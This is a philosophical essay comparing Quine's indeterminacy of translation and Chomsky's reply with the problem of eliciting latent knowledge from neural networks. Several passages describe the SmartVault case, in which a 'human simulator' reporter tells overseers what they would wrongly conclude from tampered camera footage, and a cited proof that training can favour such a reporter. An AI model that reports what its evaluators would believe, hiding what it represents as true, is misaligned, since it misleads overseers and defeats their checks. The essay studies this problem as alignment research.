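# Is There a Fact About What a Machine Believes? Indeterminacy and Underdetermination in Translating Neural Networks

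## Two ways a translation can be left open

Philosophers distinguish two cases in which the evidence fits several incompatible accounts. The choice between the accounts is underdetermined if one of them may be true and the others false, and indeterminate if no fact makes one of them right and the others wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that translation between languages is indeterminate. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in 1968 that translators face only the underdetermination found in every science.

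The same dispute now arises over neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody assigns a meaning in advance. To learn what a network represents, researchers have to pair its activations with human concepts. This is a kind of translation, and more than one pairing may fit.

### A diamond, a camera and a thief

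In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (an AI safety nonprofit), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. An AI runs the building's locks, sensors and other devices. The AI's main component is a *predictor*, a model trained to predict observations. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the footage that the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best.

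Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, or rigs the camera to show an untouched room, can look as good as one in which the diamond stays put. Yet the predictor got the video right in both cases, and it could hardly forecast the output of a rigged camera unless something in its computation tracked the rigging.

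A "belief" here is only a state that the predictor uses to make its predictions. If the predictor computes a value that tracks whether the thief has swapped the diamond, and its predictions would be worse without that value, the value is a belief about the swap. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such states when its ordinary output does not reveal them.

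The obvious tool is a *reporter*, a second model or an added part of the predictor that answers human questions using the predictor's internal state. In the simplest version, the reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening, but outputs an answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" instead of a video. People train the reporter on easy scenes that they label themselves, such as footage of an AI running the vault that is too weak to hide its tampering from viewers. They hope that a reporter that is right about the easy scenes will also be right about the hard ones.

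At least two very different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, so that fixing some of them yields probabilities for the rest. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may lack this variable and instead have one for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

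A *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor represents as true. In this example, it searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers its coordinates, and gives that option. A *human simulator* answers as a human who saw only the observations would. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

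The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a case in which the human simulator and the direct translator give different answers. A thief raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames and leaves no trace on the video. The direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is gone on attempts one to nine and safe on attempt ten, although almost nothing about the room has changed between nine and ten.

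On the easy scenes used in training, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. If the human labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying strictness of oversight, still uses the names of the two reporters to explain the problem.

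The direct translator is hard to specify because of *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the predictor's basic variables do not line up one to one with human concepts. With a grid of points the mismatch is mild, and a short loop is enough to translate between them. Christiano and colleagues also consider an AI that models atoms where people think of solid bodies, and one that forecasts society from principles about memes, without reference to what any individual believes. They worry most about networks whose inner workings do not resemble any abstraction a person would recognize. In *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

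### Apples, oranges and heaps

So several reporters fit the training data. That alone does not tell anyone whether there is a right one.

Consider a case where there plainly is a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* has a shopper who spends 10 dollars on apples at 1 dollar each and oranges at 2 dollars each. With *a* apples and *b* oranges, all that an outsider knows is

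*a* + 2*b* = 10.

That is one equation with two unknowns. It rules out six oranges, but six combinations satisfy it, from ten apples and no oranges to no apples and five oranges. The shopper's bag holds only one of them. If the outsider learns that the bag contains seven pieces of fruit, then *a* + *b* = 7, and subtracting this from the first equation gives three oranges and therefore four apples.

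The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a choice that current evidence leaves open from one that all possible evidence would leave open. If the shopper has eaten the fruit, lost the receipt and forgotten the trip, perhaps nobody can ever find out how many oranges there were, but the shopper still bought three. Even permanent underdetermination therefore does not amount to indeterminacy, because there can be a fact that nobody can discover.

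The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* starts from two undisputed claims: one grain of wheat is not a heap, and a million grains are. Competent English speakers hesitate over some pile in between, say one of forty grains. An investigator can count the grains, photograph them from every side and record every use that anyone has ever made of the word "heap". On most theories that trace vagueness to the meanings of words, none of this settles whether the pile is a heap, and no further evidence would, because the word's meaning sets no boundary at that point. Theorists of vagueness say that in such cases there is *no fact of the matter*, which is also Quine's phrase for a choice between accounts that nothing in the world settles, whether or not anyone could find it out.

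Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that "heap" does have a sharp boundary. In Williamson's version, the boundary depends on how speakers use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If they are right, the pile of forty grains either is or isn't a heap and nobody can find out which, just as with the bag of fruit. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Of those who answered the question on vagueness, 52.1% accepted or leaned toward the view that it lies in language, 24.2% toward the epistemic view, and 20.8% toward the view that it lies in the world itself (they could pick more than one). People who know all the same facts about grains and speakers can still disagree about this, in the same way that Quine and Chomsky disagreed about translation.

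Part of the reason is that the two cases look alike to someone who has only the data. The outsider with the shopping bill has a list of six combinations, all consistent with the bill. The investigator with the wheat has a list of two descriptions, "heap" and "not a heap", both consistent with the grain count and the usage records. Neither list shows whether one of its entries is true. Failing to shorten the list doesn't settle this either, since years spent looking for a lost receipt and years spent recounting grains can both leave the list unchanged. To conclude that there is no fact, one needs a separate argument about what could make an entry true, and a reason to think that we already have everything of that kind. Quine offered such an argument for translation, and explained "no fact of the matter" in terms of physical states.

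The two cases call for different responses. With the fruit, the sensible response is to look for more evidence and meanwhile accept that any guess may be false. With the heap, more counting won't help. One can instead ask how many grains there are, or accept several answers and rely only on what they have in common. Supervaluationists, who hold one of the theories that place vagueness in language, use this last idea to define truth. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. A million grains make a heap wherever one draws the line, but forty grains make one only on some ways of drawing it, so "this is a heap" is neither true nor false of forty grains.

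Someone who treats the heap like the bag of fruit will keep researching a question that has no answer. The opposite mistake is to treat the fruit like the heap and wrongly stipulate that there were two oranges, when there is a fact about how many there were.

### Both cases in one vault

The SmartVault can produce both problems, and the training loss doesn't show which one is present. Suppose someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault when the thief has carried it halfway across the threshold. One rule for reading the predictor's grid of points counts the diamond as inside if its center is inside, and another only if all of it is. Either rule gives a direct translator. If every training scene has the diamond either on its pedestal or far away, both rules get a perfect score, just as a direct translator and the human simulator do.

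But the disagreements differ in whether inspecting the room can settle them. If the human simulator's answer is that a stolen diamond is still on its pedestal, anyone who walks in can see that the answer is false. Inspection can't settle the two rules' disagreement about the threshold, because the English phrase "in the vault" isn't precise enough to determine which rule is correct, even if the predictor already represents the diamond's position to the millimeter.

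Christiano and colleagues deliberately set border cases aside. They count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model knows better. When they do discuss border cases, they mostly ask a different question instead. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly shifting physical fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If someone has since replaced the chair piece by piece, it may be unclear whether "the same chair" applies, but it is still plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. So they ask *why* the chair looks the same and are content to leave its identity open.

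In a harder example of theirs, an AI represents flu viruses, while people explain flu by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu in the usual way at a party, they think the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner made the guests ill instead, they think it should say that there was no miasma. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and that clarifying what the reporter should do would be a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning. That seems right, but it also means that "answer according to what the predictor represents" is an incomplete instruction when the human's word belongs to a theory that the predictor does not share.

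Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat the same gap more formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the value that is most probable according to the AI's own model of the world. In one example, an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the labels do not determine whether the AI will learn to predict which code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. They also prove a general result about evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor some AIs over others that do equally well in training, it may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator rather than one that answers honestly.

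This is underdetermination, and the proof depends on that. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model and the true model of the environment contain the same variables, and that each question is about one of those variables, in a language that the developers and the AI share. Under those assumptions, the AI always has an honest answer to give or withhold. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and that otherwise even defining ELK may be difficult, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

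This trouble would hardly matter if it arose only for diamonds on thresholds. It would be more worrying if a predictor were so unlike a human thinker that several complete mappings from human concepts to its variables fit everything there is to know about it, yet disagreed about a diamond in the middle of the room. There might then be no fact about what the predictor believes about the diamond, even though there would still be a fact about the diamond itself.

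That raises two questions. When several mappings from human concepts to a network's variables fit all the evidence, is one of them correct, as with the fruit, or does nothing make any of them correct, as with the heap? And does eliciting latent knowledge then have a solution that is merely hard to find, or does the problem need restating before it can have one? Quine's position on human languages sharpens the first question. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought that there is nothing to discover about meaning beyond what speakers are disposed to say and do, rather than that meanings are hard to discover.

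## Quine's argument that translation has no fact to get right

Quine argued for this view in the second chapter of *Word and Object* (1960), using a thought experiment about *radical translation*. This means translating a language that no outsider has learned, without help from an interpreter or a related language. The linguist can only watch the speakers, see roughly what they see, and question them.

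A *translation manual* is a complete rule that assigns to every sentence of one language a sentence of another. Quine concluded that two linguists could write manuals for the same language that both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet translate countless sentences in ways that are not even loosely equivalent. Speakers can have a disposition they never act on, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. So Quine allowed the linguists all the evidence about speech that they could possibly collect, including the answers speakers would give to questions that nobody will ever ask.

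### What the linguist can establish

A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and record whether speakers assent, dissent or do neither. Waiting for more remarks would be a poor test, because if the language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", a speaker will volunteer only one at a time and so won't reveal that "Animal" would also have been acceptable.

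To do that, the linguist has to recognize which words mean yes and no. Suppose speakers answer such questions with "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speakers' own remarks back to them. If they usually reply "Evet", it probably means yes. The linguist may have to drop this working hypothesis if the rest of the translation goes badly.

Quine then defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence for one speaker at one time. Its affirmative half is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence. For sight, a stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. It prompts assent only if the speaker would dissent after some other stimulation and then switch to assent on receiving this one. The negative half is defined the same way, with assent and dissent swapped. Quine used patterns of light rather than rabbits because a good enough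 fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one.

The stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not match exactly. Quine imagined a local fly that tends to accompany rabbits. People who know about the fly will assent to "Gavagai?" when they see it hovering near a half-hidden animal, but the linguist wouldn't say "Rabbit" on the same evidence. Quine thought that when the whole community knows about the fly, no experiment could separate that knowledge from what "Gavagai" means. The linguist therefore settles for stimulus meanings that nearly match.

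This method works for *observation sentences* such as "Red" or "Rabbit", on which speakers who receive the same stimulation mostly agree. It fails for "Bachelor", because people assent to "Bachelor?" on seeing a friend's face because of what they know about the friend, so the faces that prompt assent vary from speaker to speaker. For such sentences, Quine let the linguist learn the language as a child would and then, now bilingual, compare "Bachelor" with the foreign sentence by introspection. Dolan (1967), in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, objected that Quine's theory tacitly relies on a regularity in how bilinguals behave that the theory neither explains nor makes probable.

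A linguist can also test directly for some logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it turns any short sentence that speakers accept into one they reject, and vice versa. It means "and" if they accept the compound exactly when they accept each part, and "or" if they reject the compound exactly when they reject each part. A linguist who reports that a people believe plain contradictions has therefore probably mistranslated "and" or "not". Quine found no such test for "all" and "some". Whether all rabbits are timid depends on which objects "rabbit" is true of, and stimulus meaning does not determine that.

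Finally, the linguist can identify sentences that speakers would accept after any stimulation, and pairs of sentences on which a given speaker always gives the same verdict, but identifying these sentences does not translate them. Everything else in the language, including its science and religion, is still untranslated.

### How "gavagai" stays open

To go further, the linguist cuts the utterances into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings *analytical hypotheses*. They must agree, at least roughly, with the results so far. For example, they should translate a sentence that speakers accept in all circumstances into an English sentence of the same kind. Together they form a dictionary and a grammar, which yield English translations for infinitely many sentences. Most of these translations have no support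 except the analytical hypotheses.

The word "gavagai", as opposed to the one-word sentence, might be true of rabbits, of rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or of rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. Or it might name the single scattered object that consists of all rabbits, or the abstract quality of rabbithood. Pointing doesn't settle which, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it, a part of it, some of the scattered object, and a place where rabbithood appears.

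The linguist might next ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first have translated "the same". Suppose the language has a word "zik" (invented here), which the linguist uses to ask "Is this gavagai zik that gavagai?" Each time, the linguist points once in the morning and once in the evening. Two manuals could interpret the answers as follows.

| | Manual 1 | Manual 2 |
|---|---|---|
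| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| "zik" | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| One rabbit, pointed to twice; the speaker says yes | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit (true) | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage (true) |
| Two different rabbits; the speaker says no | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit (false) | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage (false) |

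The change to "zik" offsets the change to "gavagai", but other translations must change too. If speakers say that there is one gavagai in a cage all afternoon, the second manual can't translate their word for "one" in the usual way, because the cage contains many rabbit stages over an afternoon. Quine held that adjusting the translations of plurals, pronouns and the like could handle all such cases, but he did not work out the adjustments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate in which Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed objections based on further questioning of the speaker, and Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a sufficiently odd manual could accommodate the answers.

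### Guesses with nothing to be right about

Quine drew his main conclusion in sections 15 and 16 of the book. The linguist's translation of the sentence "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" is a genuine hypothesis, because the stimulus meanings of the two sentences are either roughly alike or not, whatever the linguist guesses. No similar fact determines whether the word "gavagai" should be translated as "rabbit" or "rabbit stage". Quine denied that there was "an objective matter to be right or wrong about" in this choice, rather than claiming that the linguist cannot be sure of the answer.

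Quine also warned against taking a manual's success as evidence for the parts of it that nobody can check. Those parts can't cause trouble in conversation, since by assumption no speech disposition counts against them.

Quine never produced two complete rival translation manuals for a real language. He explained that linguists know each language through a single tradition of translation, and that constructing a rival would mean redoing all the work. He instead asked readers to reflect on how few sentences can be tested directly and how much the linguist builds on them. He wrote that there could be "no doubt" that rivals exist, but that reflection doesn't seem to justify so much confidence.

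Section 16 lists reasons why people overlook the indeterminacy, and several of them concern how linguists work. For example, linguists prefer to match a short word with "rabbit" and a long phrase with "rabbit part". Quine thought this was a sensible policy, but not a law about how people speak. Once linguists have translated "the same" and a few similar expressions, they can settle so much by questioning speakers that it is easy to forget those first translations were a choice. Quine also thought that one manual's translation of a sentence might be true and another's false, as long as no stimulation would encourage anyone to assent to either. He therefore meant more than that a sentence can have several good paraphrases.

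Quine considered the objection that someone fluent in both languages must know which translations are right. He was willing to grant that, in a bilingual's brain, a sentence and its translations all correspond to a single neural condition. But he replied that the bilingual then merely has a private set of analytical hypotheses, which is "somehow in his nerves". Another bilingual could have an incompatible set and still match the first in everything they are disposed to say within either language. They would differ only when asked to translate. A brain scan might therefore reveal which translation manual each of them uses, but it would not make either manual correct. This passage bears more directly on neural networks than any other in the chapter, because researchers can read a network's activations in full, and Quine denies here that there is a fact about which translation is right even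 when the investigator can look inside the head.

Quine then compared translation with physics. He held that people can call a sentence true only from within some theory of the world, and can call sentences of different languages synonymous only relative to some set of analytical hypotheses. But he denied that this makes synonymy "no worse off than truth in physics". People always have some theory of the world, which stays fixed while they ask what is true, but they have no standing set of analytical hypotheses when they ask what a foreigner meant. Two equally good translation manuals can then give contrary answers.

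On its own, this reason is weak because it describes what people usually hold fixed, and a linguist could decide to hold a translation manual fixed too. A few pages later, Quine even wrote that speech dispositions underdetermine translation to the same degree that all possible sensory evidence underdetermines our theories in general. Chomsky understandably saw one problem rather than two. Quine gave a better reason ten years later.

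### Translating a foreign physicist

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had treated "gavagai" as the basis of his doctrine and hoped to refute the doctrine by solving the example. He offered an argument that starts from physics instead. Every observation sentence can be paired with every place and time, whether or not anyone was there to observe. Some of the resulting sentences are true and the others are false. Quine held that all the true ones together are still compatible with physical theories that contradict each other. We can call two such theories A and B.

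Newton's physics provides an illustration, though not one of Quine's. Newton believed in absolute space, so a body could be at rest or in motion regardless of its relation to other bodies. Suppose that in theory A the center of mass of the universe is at absolute rest, and in theory B it drifts north at one meter per second. The theories contradict each other, but all bodies have the same relative positions and motions in both, so no observation can decide between them.

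Suppose that a linguist who accepts A translates the work of a foreign physicist. The linguist can match the observation sentences of the two languages by their stimulus meanings. For the theoretical sentences, the linguist has only analytical hypotheses, which Quine thought were ultimately justified by the fact that the implied observation sentences match up. But A and B imply the same observation sentences, so the linguist can translate the physicist as believing either A or B, and both translations meet that standard.

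Showing the foreigner new data won't help, because A and B both fit any data. Asking about theory won't help either, because the foreigner answers in the foreign language and the linguist can interpret the answers with either manual. In the Newtonian case, one manual translates some foreign word as "at absolute rest" and the other translates it as "drifting north at one meter per second". The second manual shifts all the other terms for absolute velocities by the same amount.

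The linguist might still use simplicity to choose which theory to ascribe to the foreigner. If B gives shorter and more direct translations, the linguist can ascribe B to the foreigner while continuing to believe A. If both give clumsy translations, the linguist may conclude that the foreigner holds some other theory, or no coherent theory. Quine needed only the possibility that A and B do about equally well. Then the choice depends on which manual the linguist happened to find first.

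This explains why Quine called the indeterminacy of translation *additional* to the underdetermination of physics. Even after the linguist has settled on A, and with it on what the physical world is like, the question of which theory to ascribe to the foreigner is still open. The same point was central to Quine's answer to Chomsky, and he later restated it in terms of arrangements of physical states. He thought that studying the foreigner's brain would not settle the question either. He found it reasonable to expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuine difference between mental states, but not behind every difference that people can put into words. He doubted that it even makes sense to ask whether the foreigner *really* believes A or B.

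The argument applies only where all possible observations fail to settle which physical theory is true. Someone who thinks they fail to settle only the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine himself thought that they fail to settle even ordinary claims about ordinary objects, and that the translation of those claims is indeterminate too.

The argument assumes that theories like A and B exist. Quine addressed it to readers who already accepted that assumption, but he later became less sure of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* points out, anyone can make a "rival" to a theory just by respelling one of its terms, and in 1975 Quine called it an open question whether a complete theory of the world would have a rival that one could not turn back into the original by reinterpreting predicates. The Newtonian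 pair would not meet this condition, because reinterpreting the words for absolute velocity turns A into B.

The argument also assumes that a translation of a theory only has to match observation sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a translation must presumably also preserve the links among sentences, such as the fact that someone who accepts one sentence will probably accept another. The two Newtonian manuals meet this stricter requirement, since shifting every velocity by the same amount leaves all the inferences intact. But they meet it because A and B have the same structure, and translations between less similar theories might well fail.

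According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk argued that this second assumption makes the rest of the argument unnecessary. If correct translation requires only matching observation sentences, and several manuals do that, translation is already indeterminate without any appeal to physics. If correct translation requires more, the argument fails. Kirk seems right that the argument depends mostly on this assumption, but the physics still gives a reason to expect that there are two different theories to ascribe.

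### Whole sentences and single words

The 1970 article also separates two claims that *Word and Object* had conflated. As a one-word sentence, "Gavagai" has a determinate translation, because a speaker would give the same verdict on "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" on every occasion. But it remains open which things the word refers to. Quine called this the inscrutability of terms, and others call it the indeterminacy of reference. The claim about the foreign physicist is stronger, because there the two manuals give conflicting translations of whole sentences.

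Translations that disagree about what words refer to can also disagree about whether a sentence is true. Quine took an example from Gilbert Harman, in which someone translates talk of numbers into talk of sets. On John von Neumann's method, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and "3 is a member of 5" is true. On Ernst Zermelo's method, each number after 0 is the set that contains only the number before it, so 5 is {4} and the same sentence is false. Both methods get arithmetic right. Quine admitted that the example is limited, because "3 is a member of 5" is nonsense to anyone who isn't already treating numbers as sets.

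Quine had a much more general argument about reference alone, which Reynolds's *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* describes as Quine's favorite. A *proxy function f* pairs each object with another object. For example, it could pair a physical object with its space-time complement, which is everything in space and time except that object. A speaker's words can then be reinterpreted so that a name that referred to *a* now refers to *f*(*a*), and a predicate that was true of *x* is now true of *f*(*x*) instead. "Fido is asleep" then means that the complement of Fido is the complement of something asleep, which is true exactly when Fido is asleep. Since the two changes cancel out in every sentence, nothing the speaker says or accepts can reveal which interpretation is right. Asking whether "Fido" means the dog or its complement doesn't help, because the reinterpretation applies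 to the answer too. Nimtz's *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (2005) explains that the argument needs both the premise that the use of language is compatible with many different reference relations and the premise that use alone determines reference. The proxy functions establish only the first premise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine wrote in 1986 that the indeterminacy of reference has a "trivial proof", but called the indeterminacy of whole sentences a "conjecture". In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom (1995) judges that the indeterminacy of sentences is a matter of degree and probably not very high.

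The unproved claim, that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate, is the important one for someone trying to find out what a predictor believes. Two reporters that differed only by a proxy function would assign different objects to the predictor's variables, but they would give the same answer when asked whether the diamond was in the room or whether a theft had occurred. Two acceptable reporters could give opposite answers to such questions only if the unproved claim were true.

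### Why not a hidden fact about reference?

Quine thought that none of the rival translation manuals he described is the uniquely correct one. In his view, there is no hidden fact that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Alexander George (2014) explains why in *Quine's Indeterminacy*. Paternity is a natural relation between two people, so a man can be a child's father even if all the records and DNA are gone. Quine was a realist about such hidden facts, but he did not think reference was a relation of this kind. If it were, the existence of several equally good manuals would show only that we can't tell what "gavagai" refers to.

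On George's reading, Quine thought that to say a foreigner's word refers to rabbits is to say that a correct translation manual pairs it with our word "rabbit". A manual is correct if it fits the speakers' observable behavior. There is no relation beyond this pairing for the manual to describe well or badly. If another manual fits the behavior equally well but pairs the word with "rabbit stage", there is no further question about which of the two the word really refers to.

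This also removes an apparent paradox. Quine held that the reference of a neighbor's word "rabbit" is indeterminate even if the neighbor speaks exactly as he does, yet he insisted that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. George explains that the second claim is trivial and that anyone accepts it in using English, just as they accept that "Rabbits eat grass" is true if and only if rabbits eat grass. The claim isn't a result of translation, and questions about reference become substantial only when one person translates another.

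George distinguishes the indeterminacy of reference, which Quine argued for at length, from its *relativity* to a translation manual, which Quine mostly took for granted. Only the relativity rules out a hidden fact about what words refer to. A critic who thinks reference is a natural relation, perhaps a causal one between words and things, can accept all of Quine's manuals and still reject his conclusion.

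*Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* (Decock, 2010) quotes Quine's reason for considering only behavior. He agreed with critics that indeterminacy follows from his behaviorism, and rejected only their suggestion that this discredits behaviorism. He wrote that linguists, unlike psychologists, have no choice but to be behaviorists, because all of us learn language by observing what other people say and do.

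Even if only behavior counts, the linguist has to know which behavior counts and how to weigh it. In his later work, Quine advised the linguist to prefer translations that give speakers sensible beliefs, unless this makes their grammar too complicated for children to have learned. He thought there could be no rule for how to trade sensible beliefs against simple grammar. Bostrom objects that the indeterminacy thesis is then only as clear as Quine's account of the evidence. If the linguist may use all the evidence from psychology about which beliefs people are likely to hold, there may be far fewer rival translation manuals than Quine supposed.

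George finds a problem even in the most basic part of that evidence, the speaker's assent. Quine needed assent to be publicly observable, so it could not be an inner act of agreement. He once suggested identifying it with the activation of certain muscle fibers, including those used in speech. But people can observe those fibers in an operating room, not in the ordinary conversations where they learn a language and find out what others mean. George concludes that Quine had no solution, which leaves it unclear exactly what evidence the rival manuals are supposed to fit.

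## Chomsky's reply that this is ordinary underdetermination

Chomsky answered Quine in a 1968 article called *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*. He agreed that a linguist's translations go beyond anything that speakers are disposed to say, but he denied that this makes translation unusual. Physicists' theories go beyond the observations too, and Quine did not conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Written out in steps, the argument is:

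1. Every theory that goes beyond its data has rivals that fit the same data.
2. A theory of what a foreigner's sentences mean goes beyond its data.
3. So it has rivals that fit the same data.
4. Physical theories have such rivals too, and this does not show that physics has nothing to be right about.
5. So the existence of rival translations does not show that translation has nothing to be right about.

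On this view, "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" are like two of the six combinations of fruit that fit the shopper's bill. McGinn's *Determinacy of Translation* gives a more extreme case from physics. Space might be Newtonian most of the time and become Einsteinian whenever anyone tests it. No observation logically excludes this, but nobody concludes that space is indeterminate between the two.

Chomsky's own words suggest that he thinks there are facts in both physics and translation, though some philosophers have taken him to mean that neither has any. The five steps are compatible with both readings, since their conclusion is only that the two fields are alike. But in a passage quoted by Quine (1968), in *To Chomsky*, Chomsky complains that linguists are "for some reason, not permitted to have a 'tentative theory'" of a language, as physicists are of nature. A tentative theory is one that might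 turn out to be true. Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, also takes the conclusion to be that linguistics' only problem is the familiar one of too little evidence.

### Why only dispositions to respond?

Chomsky also thought that Quine's stronger conclusion depended on assumptions about how people learn languages. According to Hornstein, Chomsky took Quine to assume that a child is born with a sense of which stimulations resemble each other, based on simple physical features, and learns the rest by conditioning. If so, a speaker's knowledge of a language would consist of little more than dispositions to respond, and a linguist who had recorded them all would have missed nothing. Chomsky called this view of learning an "implausible and quite unsubstantiated empirical claim" about what the mind brings to the task.

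He found it implausible because children know much more than they could learn from what they hear. They hear a finite number of sentences, many of them broken off or garbled, yet they come to understand an unlimited number. Adults don't correct them systematically, and children mostly ignore the corrections they do get. They seem to take in mainly simple sentences, but end up knowing how complicated ones work.

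In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky illustrated this with yes-or-no questions. A child who hears "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" could infer that one forms a question by moving the first "is" to the front. For "The man who is tall is in the room", that rule gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?" Children don't say this, but move the "is" of the main clause, although the simple sentences they have heard fit both rules. Chomsky concluded that the mind's innate capacity for language keeps children from ever considering the first rule.

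Here two rules fit the child's data, and there is a fact about which one the child follows. But a linguist can discover that fact by prompting the child to ask a longer question. The two rules lead to different dispositions to speak, so Quine could accept this fact without changing his view. Chomsky needs a fact that *all* of a speaker's dispositions to speak would not settle.

Quine and Chomsky disagreed about cases where two grammars generate exactly the same sentences by different rules. Quine held that English speakers' behavior fits both grammars, and that a rule guides people's behavior only if they know it and can state it. Chomsky and his followers thought that speakers could have one of the two grammars in their heads and use it without being able to state it. Quine's distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by one doesn't refute this psychological claim.

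Chomsky charged that Quine had limited the evidence without argument. Part of the charge was that Quine had arbitrarily picked one experiment, in which a linguist asks speakers to assent or dissent, out of everything people do with language. Quine had a good answer to this part. Dispositions to assent are among people's dispositions to speak, so he was free to use whichever dispositions were most informative, and he had already explained why waiting for speakers to volunteer remarks would not work.

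Quine's more general limit to observable behavior rested on the claim that people learn language only by observing others. Pagin (1995) describes this as an argument from a premise about knowledge to a conclusion about what there is. That step can be challenged, because even if children have only public cues to learn from, they may end up with more than those cues contain. If an innate mechanism takes children from the same poor evidence to the same grammar, then two speakers share something definite that neither could have inferred from the other's behavior.

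But Quine denied that he had ever thought people learn sentences only as unstructured wholes, and he welcomed any innate mechanisms for language, "however elaborate", that Chomsky could make intelligible and plausible. So his thesis doesn't depend on the crude theory of learning that Chomsky attributed to him. It would survive the discovery of a rich innate grammar as long as that grammar, together with everything else in a speaker's head, did not make one translation manual the only correct one.

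Chomsky later turned his complaint about evidence into one about double standards. In *Empiricism and Rationalism* (1977), an interview, he said that empiricists had developed "a kind of mind-body dualism", because they study the body as a natural object but do not study the mind the same way. In *Rules and Representations* (1980), he compared linguists with astronomers who can observe only the light from the sun's outer layers and must infer the reactions inside. If someone grants that the astronomers' theory explains all the evidence but asks whether the reactions are real, the astronomers can only present the same evidence again. Chomsky thought that linguists who posit structures in the mind are in the same position and owe no further proof.

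Chomsky's comparison with the sun works well for grammar, because a grammar in a speaker's head would help cause speech, as reactions in the sun cause light. Whether it works for translation is less clear, because a manual pairs a foreigner's sentences with ours, and the pairing doesn't cause anything the foreigner does. To use the comparison for translation, Chomsky would have to find a state of the foreigner that causes something and that only one manual describes correctly.

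### What would remain after the whole truth about nature

Quine agreed that in translation, as in physics, conflicting accounts would fit all possible observations. A physicist answering a theoretical question relies on the current theory, not some unknown rival, and a linguist reporting what a foreigner said likewise relies on the current translation manual. Linguists could therefore have their tentative theories. "Translation is fine and should go on", Quine wrote. But he wanted to change the belief that each sentence expresses one definite idea, which people suppose they can identify by intuition even when no behavior could confirm it.

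Quine thought the parallel fails because there is no standard higher than physics by which to judge physics. So he proposed taking current physics as true, including electrons and curved space-time, and adding every other truth about nature, even those nobody will ever discover. He held that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even all this truth", which is what he meant by calling it "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of physics.

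The whole truth about nature would settle how many oranges the shopper bought, but Quine thinks it would leave open which theory a foreign physicist believes.

Chomsky's reply does answer the five-step argument as it stands. If Quine had inferred that there is no fact about which translation manual is right merely because rival manuals fit the data, the comparison with physics would have refuted him. But he claims that rival manuals would fit even all the facts. Physics can also have rival theories that fit all the data, even if only one of them fits all the facts.

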